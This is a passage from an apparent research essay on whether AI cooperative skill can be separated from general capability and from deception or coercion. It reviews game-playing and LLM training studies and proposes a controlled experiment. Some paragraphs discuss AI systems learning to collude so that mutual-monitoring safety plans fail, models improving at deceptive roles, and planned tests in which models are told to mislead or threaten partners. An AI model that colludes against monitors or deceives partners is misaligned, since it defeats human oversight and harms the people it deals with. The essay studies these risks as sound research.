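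The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because what happened in primates need not always happen. Evolution may have had to enlarge much of the brain to improve one part of it, but developers can teach an AI one specific skill. In one of Jha and colleagues' tasks, each agent holds a number, and the team has to produce a sorted list of all the numbers. An agent that learns to wait until it has heard from every teammate has become better at cooperating, but it is hard to see how this would help it with chemistry.

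The case for spillover is stronger if the "system" is a whole group of agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how many AGI agents might coordinate to form a superintelligent collective, much as people form organisations that can do more than any member. If four agents each have a 20% chance of solving a problem and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If they tell each other which approaches have failed, the chance may rise further, even though no agent has become more capable outside the group. In a search task, Jha and colleagues report gains of up to 9.4 percentage points over independent attempts. For a group, then, better cooperation is often greater capability. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to improve one without the other, and it would exist even if primate intelligence had evolved entirely through foraging.

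### Does learning to cooperate also teach deception?

From primate origins, the dual-use claim would follow in this way:

1. Primate social intelligence evolved through both cooperation and rivalry.
2. So skill at cooperating and skill at deceiving and coercing have a shared cause.
3. Abilities with a shared cause are inseparable.
4. So nobody can make an AI system better at cooperating without making it better at deceiving and coercing.

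The first premise is plausible because cooperation creates opportunities for cheats, and some formal models support it. But the third premise is false. A shared cause explains why two things appeared together, but they are inseparable only if they still depend on each other or on a shared part. For example, heavy rain can fill a reservoir and flood a cellar, and the owner can still pump out the cellar without emptying the reservoir.

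Dafoe and colleagues make a better argument, which is that cooperation and coercion require some of the same abilities. Understanding what others want helps an agent find deals that suit them, but also helps it find their weaknesses. An agent that can bind itself to a course of action can make believable promises and threats. To communicate honestly with a partner who has different interests, an agent has to learn which messages others will believe, and a liar needs to know that too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* makes the same point about understanding and commitment.

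Coercion can also be part of cooperation. A legal contract works partly because each side agrees to accept a penalty for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups may be a good way to teach cooperation, but agents trained this way would probably also learn to compete and coerce. This point is weaker than the others because it applies to only one training method, and developers might find another.

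A simple model makes the difference clearer. Let u be how well an agent understands others, c what it knows only about making agreements, and d what it knows only about deceiving:

cooperative skill = u × c

deceptive skill = u × d

Suppose cooperative skill is understanding (u) multiplied by a factor specific to cooperation (c), and deceptive skill is u multiplied by a factor specific to deception (d). If u is 0.5 and both c and d are 0.6, each skill is 0.30. Raising u to 0.75 raises both skills to 0.45. Raising c to 0.9 instead also raises cooperative skill to 0.45, but leaves deceptive skill at 0.30. The dual-use claim is therefore true of improvements in understanding, but not of cooperative skill as a whole if there is anything like c to improve.

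Dafoe and colleagues suggest several candidates. Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, may favour cooperation because the receiver can ignore them if listening doesn't help. Agreements that bind every party may be safer than one-sided commitments, which can serve as threats. Trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations would all help honest agents more than dishonest ones. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also recommends prioritising advances of this kind. In the 2025 interview, Dafoe adds that two AI delegates could bargain inside a sealed environment and send out only the agreed deal or a message that they reached none. Neither side would then have to worry that the other will learn its secrets and use them later.

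Most of these proposals change the setting in which agents meet rather than the agents themselves. They could increase cooperation without making any system better at manipulating people. But they only partly answer the dual-use claim, because an agent has to rely on its own abilities when no mediator or sealed environment is available.

Researchers may also need to treat deception and coercion separately. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines deception as giving another agent false information, and coercion as changing its incentives by threatening or imposing costs. Verified observations would make deception harder but would do little against an agent that openly threatens to withhold something its partner needs. Agents often combine the two, though, such as by lying about a partner's alternatives to make a threat more effective.

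Dafoe and colleagues also argue that the link may do little harm even if it is unavoidable. Gains in cooperation add up, while gains in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, just as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. This argument is reasonable if everyone improves together, but it is much weaker if AI systems improve and people don't.

Cooperation can do harm without any deception or coercion among the cooperators. Companies that fix prices, for example, cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Some safety plans use AI systems to monitor one another, and those plans could fail if the systems learned to collude. Dafoe thinks this is probably one of the biggest downsides of research on cooperative AI. Even completely removing deceptive skill from cooperative skill would not solve this problem, because colluding systems can be honest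 with each other.

The Cooperative AI Foundation treats separability as an open question. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it invites research on how far beneficial cooperative capabilities can be developed ahead of harmful ones. It also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. A system might be able to deceive but rarely do so, which would make the dual-use claim less worrying without making it false.

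### The strongest version leaves evolution out

The best argument for inseparability replaces shared history with shared problems:

1. To cooperate well in many different settings, a system has to predict agents that respond to it, plan several moves ahead, remember what others have done and find arrangements that benefit everyone.
2. Similar problems require similar computations, whether evolution or training produced the system that solves them.
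3. Many nonsocial tasks also require prediction, planning and memory, while deception and coercion require predicting other agents.
4. So cooperative skill shares much of its machinery with general capability, and some of it with deception and coercion.

Humphrey's comparison of social interaction with chess already contains much of this argument. Strong chess players learn which lines of play to ignore and look further ahead along the few that matter. Someone planning a negotiation or an experiment has to do the same, whatever originally made primates clever.

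The task in which agents share numbers shows how a problem can impose the same requirements on very different minds. Suppose each message has a 90% chance of being sent, read and recorded correctly. In a team of four, each agent needs three messages and gets them all 73% of the time (0.9³). In a team of sixteen, each needs fifteen and gets them all only 21% of the time. Equally reliable human clerks passing notes would face the same odds. The number of possible combinations of teammates who have and haven't reported also rises, from 8 to 32,768. Memorising a response to each becomes impractical, so any successful agent needs a general rule, such as waiting until every teammate has reported.

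Evans and colleagues report evidence for the same conclusion. When developers reward language models only for accurate reasoning, the models produce more text that resembles a conversation, with questions and corrections from different perspectives. Strengthening this tendency made the models more accurate. Hard reasoning and discussion may therefore have something in common. But the perspectives within one model all serve the same goal, whereas much of the difficulty of cooperation comes from agents having different goals.

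The second premise is also too strong, because two systems can solve the same problem in different ways. Birds and aeroplanes both need lift, but only birds flap their wings. This is particularly true when the problem is narrow enough to solve with a few fixed rules. The premise is most convincing for open-ended cooperation, where partners, interests and circumstances keep changing and a few fixed rules would not be enough.

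With that restriction, the argument best supports the by-product claim. A system that predicts, plans and remembers well across many tasks already has much of what it needs to cooperate, though it may still lack knowledge of its partners or a way to earn their trust. The argument also supports the dual-use claim for the ability to understand others, but not for everything that helps agents cooperate.

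A social origin gives the spillover claim much less support, because cooperative skill can depend on general capability and still improve without more of it. Suppose a system's general capability would allow a cooperative skill of 80 units, but its actual skill is only 50. Developers could add 30 units by teaching it to draw up agreements, check promises and repair misunderstandings. They would have to increase its general capability only to go beyond 80. The room for separate progress therefore depends on how far AI systems fall short of the cooperation they are already capable of learning, which comparisons of primates can't measure.

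## What do AI systems show about separating cooperative skill from general capability?

Researchers can test an AI system before and after training it on one kind of task to see whether its other abilities change too. The evidence so far comes from specialised game players, comparisons of many language models, and training experiments. It bears on all three claims: general capability brings cooperative skill (by-product), better cooperation always brings more general capability (spillover), and better cooperation always brings better deception and coercion (dual-use).

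### Narrow programs that cooperate

Meta's 2022 program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Cicero as a language model combined with a separate planning algorithm, and describes its play as human-level. Cicero had no comparable ability outside the game, which suggests that skilled negotiation does not always require broad general capability.

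The case is weaker than it looks, because the language model already had some general competence before it learned anything about Diplomacy. Meta started with a model trained on ordinary internet text, then trained it on messages from human games. The original model could already write fluent English, and it had probably learned something about how people make offers and excuses.

The planner is better evidence that cooperative skill can be separated from general capability. It worked only on Diplomacy, so adding it could make the program a better negotiator without making it better at chemistry. That counts against the spillover claim, at least within a single game. But cooperative skill in the broader sense has to carry over to new kinds of problems, and a Diplomacy planner doesn't help with those.

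Cicero is also a poor test of the dual-use claim. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) point out that two players whose interests conflict overall may still cooperate against a third. A program that gets better at winning allies in Diplomacy therefore also gets better at defeating the other players.

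The card game Hanabi is a cleaner case because players share a single score, so nobody gains by misleading a partner. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. The program in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) learned by playing with copies of itself, and then cooperated successfully with programs of quite different design. Its training didn't reward deception, but may still have made it better at working out what a partner knows, which would also help a deceiver.

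### Do social and general scores rise together?

Language models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests, close to the share Reader and colleagues found across primate species.

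Other analyses divide the abilities more finely. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a general component, a second for reasoning and a third for programming, but warned that such results depend heavily on which models and benchmarks researchers choose. These benchmarks were not chosen to measure cooperation, so the general component can't show whether cooperative skill varies with the other abilities.

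A shared factor may also reflect only the models' size and how much text they learned from. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) made an early case for using factor analysis on language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. Larger size and more training text alone may improve both a model's arithmetic and its politeness, just as separate modules could grow together in a larger primate brain.

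Model size and training data can produce a strong correlation between social and general scores. If each score has a correlation of 0.82 with size and training data, and nothing else connects the two scores, their correlation with each other will be about 0.67 (0.82²).

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, found a correlation of almost exactly that size, 0.68, between two social abilities, mentalizing and understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words (pragmatics). They tested 48 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of mentalizing questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. After they controlled for model size and for whether developers had given a model further training after its initial training, mentalizing scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did.

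This is some evidence of a social ability that goes beyond skill with language. But Tsvilodub and colleagues sorted the models into only three size bands, the lowest running from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, so greater size could still raise both scores within a band. Their language tests covered grammar and simple inferences between sentences, so the result doesn't show whether social ability is separate from skill at mathematics or science.

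Damaging a model gives more direct evidence of what an ability depends on. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identified parameters that strongly affected mentalizing, excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary text prediction, and replaced the remaining ones with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters (about 80,000 out of 8 billion) clearly harmed mentalizing, while changing random ones did not. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell in most models that use a particular method of tracking word order. The damage seems to have made it harder for these models to track the positions of words in a text.

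Mentalizing in these models therefore depends partly on general mechanisms, but improving mentalizing would not necessarily improve other abilities. Someone who loses their glasses will be worse at reading both faces and maps, but practice with faces will not make them better with maps. Mentalizing is also only one part of cooperative skill, since a model can correctly identify what its partner wants and still fail to find a deal that suits them both.

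### What happens when researchers train social skills?

Training experiments are stronger evidence, because they change one ability and measure another in the same model. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations in which characters with private goals negotiate, collaborate or compete. They trained it first to imitate GPT-4, then on its own most successful conversations. Its score for achieving its character's goals rose from 5.07 to 7.62 out of 10, matching GPT-4's, while its performance on MMLU stayed about the same.

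This is the training result that comes closest to refuting the spillover claim. But GPT-4 also graded the conversations, and it was too generous to the trained model. On a harder set of conversations, GPT-4 rated the trained model at 5.71 and itself at 5.89, while people gave them 4.29 and 5.25. The score also measures success at the character's own goal, such as persuading a reluctant friend to come on a trip, whether or not the friend is better off. MMLU largely tests knowledge, so it could miss a change in reasoning.

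Sometimes social training does not produce a usable social skill. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers on mentalizing tests. On one test about conversations, accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. On a test they kept out of training, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

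Sarangi and Salam trained the model on stories about nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Bob thinks. Questions with more layers should be harder, but the trained model got 94.2% of the four-layer questions right and only 73.3% of the one-layer questions. It had probably learned patterns in how the researchers generated the stories instead of learning to track beliefs. An experiment like this can't test the spillover claim, because a skill can't spill over unless the model has acquired it.

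Liu and colleagues found clear transfer from games to general reasoning when they trained models to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. A base model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. However, one player's gain was the other's loss in all three games, so none of them rewarded an arrangement that benefited both. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, so negotiation can't have been essential. Gains were also much smaller, at 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points, in two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length. Part of the large gain may therefore have come from the base model learning to use abilities it already had.

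The same experiment bears on the dual-use claim. After training on negotiation, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent in a game called Truth and Deception rose from 49.6% to 82.8%, but it rose almost as much, to 79.9%, after training on tic-tac-toe. Most of the improvement evidently had nothing to do with negotiation in particular, so it does not show a direct link between bargaining and deceit.

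Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, used a more social game, a murder mystery in which characters question one another and vote on who did it. The innocent characters win if they identify the murderer, who wins by escaping the vote. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model typically gained 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on mathematics and on following instructions, with little change on MMLU. More complicated stories produced larger gains in mathematics. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to social learning, but all the training methods they compared used the same murder mysteries. Without a model trained on non-social puzzles, we can't tell whether interacting with other characters mattered.

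It is also doubtful that the model became better at cooperating. An AI grader rated its conversations more highly, but innocent characters won less often after training. In the complicated stories, their win rate against an untrained murderer fell from 58.1% to 42.7%, while the murderer's win rate against untrained opponents rose from 41.9% to 53.1% with training. Some of this may be chance, but if the figures are right, the model improved at mathematics while getting worse at the role that required pooling clues, so the mathematical gain is unlikely to have come from cooperative skill. The model also improved at the murderer's role, which depended on deception.

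Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, come closest to providing the missing comparison. They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on different games, including a small version of Hanabi, and tested them on the same seven sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. The models worked alone, in a cooperative team, and in a system where agents debate the answer. Their average scores, in per cent, were:

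| Training game | Alone | In a cooperative team | In a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 79.14 | 72.45 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 80.15 | 75.01 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 81.54 | 74.54 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.05 | 81.54 | 73.70 |

Working alone, the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, gained 1.3 percentage points, and the one trained on tic-tac-toe gained 2.8. If cooperation were specially connected to general capability, Hanabi should have helped more. Yuan and colleagues report that cooperative training was particularly useful in cooperative teams, but training on poker produced the same average there. These differences are small, and some of the tests are short. One competition exam has only 30 problems, so the Hanabi model's gain on it, from 36.7% to 43.3%, amounts to two more correct answers.

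The tic-tac-toe model also got better at the small version of Hanabi without training on that game. This gives the by-product claim some support, because practice at planning turns in a competitive game improved performance in a cooperative one.

Transfer in the other direction may need deliberate effort. According to *Stratagem* (2026), a basic barrier to transfer is that reasoning tends to stay tied to a particular game. Its training method gives extra weight to reasoning that looks useful outside the game, and produced strong gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. If researchers have to select for transfer to get much of it, they can presumably also choose training that produces less.

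### Does better reasoning make models less cooperative?

Researchers have also tested the connection in the other direction, by strengthening a model's reasoning and observing how it behaves towards others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and can keep them or put them into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But a contributor gets back only 50 points from their own 100, so each player does better by keeping the points, whatever the others do.

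Li and Shirado ran 100 trials with each of eight models, four of them designed to reason at length before answering. The number of trials in which each model contributed was:

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same model with extended thinking: 93 |

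Paired models may differ in ways other than reasoning, but Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. When they made GPT-4o work through five or six steps before deciding, it contributed about 60% less often. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

These results reflect willingness to cooperate rather than ability. Players in this game choose between two options and can't talk to each other, make promises or propose deals, so they have little opportunity to use cooperative skill. A model that understands the game perfectly may keep its points to maximize its own score. GPT-4o nearly always contributes, but this isn't evidence of skill either, since it makes the model easy to exploit.

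A ten-round version comes closer to testing ability. Groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models averaged 740. The o1 models did badly even by a selfish standard, because each would have earned more if they had all cooperated. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. However, the models still couldn't communicate, and Li and Shirado told them only that future interactions were uncertain.

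Reasoning may improve the understanding that cooperation requires even while it reduces generosity. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that models trained to reason solve mentalizing problems more reliably, probably because they make better use of existing abilities rather than finding new ways to reason. This finding about ability fits the by-product claim. Li and Shirado's results don't refute that claim, since a system may be able to cooperate but not do so.

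The drop in cooperation also depends on the model, and probably on its training. Claude's contribution rate fell by only six percentage points. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, which may behave differently.

### An experiment that could tell the three claims apart

A better experiment would give several copies of one model equal amounts of training on different tasks:

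| Training | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Bargaining and joint work, with changing partners who can all gain | Raises cooperative skill |
| The same tasks, with recorded partners who do not react | Shows whether responsive partners matter |
| Puzzles of equal length and difficulty, with no partners | Shows what any training with rewards would achieve |
| No extra training | Provides the starting point |

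The recorded partners would serve as a control, as an unresponsive device would for Humphrey's social robot. Researchers would then test every copy on unfamiliar problems in cooperation, deception, coercion, mathematics, science and programming.

Testers should assign the goals so that willingness doesn't affect the results. In the cooperation tests, each model would be told to make all parties as well off as possible. A low score would then reflect either poor skill or a failure to follow instructions, and a separate test could check for the second. In the deception and coercion tests, the model would be told to mislead or threaten simulated partners. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo similarly distinguish performing well among other agents from being sociable. They also show that the gap between social and general intelligence depends on which partners and settings the tester chooses, so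 the tests would need many of both.

A useful measure of cooperative skill is the share of the possible gain that a group achieves:

score = (joint payoff reached − joint payoff without a deal) / (best possible joint payoff − joint payoff without a deal)

If the parties would have 40 points in total without a deal and 100 with the best one, a deal worth 85 scores 0.75. A deal that leaves any party worse off should score zero, whatever the total. Otherwise, a model could score well by sacrificing one partner for the others.

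Suppose that cooperation training raises cooperation scores by 20 percentage points and general scores by 3, while training on the puzzles raises cooperation scores by 5 and general scores by 3. Cooperation training would then have added 15 more points of cooperation than the puzzles did, with no extra gain in general capability, and the 3-point general gain would probably be an effect of training of any kind. To refute the spillover claim outright, researchers would still need a version of cooperation training that improves cooperation but leaves general scores unchanged. If deception and coercion scores also stayed unchanged while cooperation improved, the dual-use claim would be false as well.

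The copies trained on puzzles would test part of the by-product claim by showing whether cooperation improves when researchers train only nonsocial abilities. Researchers should also give the cooperation tests to the models that are best at science and programming, and let them communicate freely. A poor score from one of these models would be evidence against the claim.

The experiment would have to be much larger than most so far. When two models each get about half the answers right, measuring the difference between their scores with a standard error of one percentage point takes around 5,000 independent questions. Researchers would also have to repeat each kind of training several times and use models of different sizes, since most existing training studies used models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters.

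A failure to separate the abilities would be harder to interpret than a success, because another kind of training might still work.
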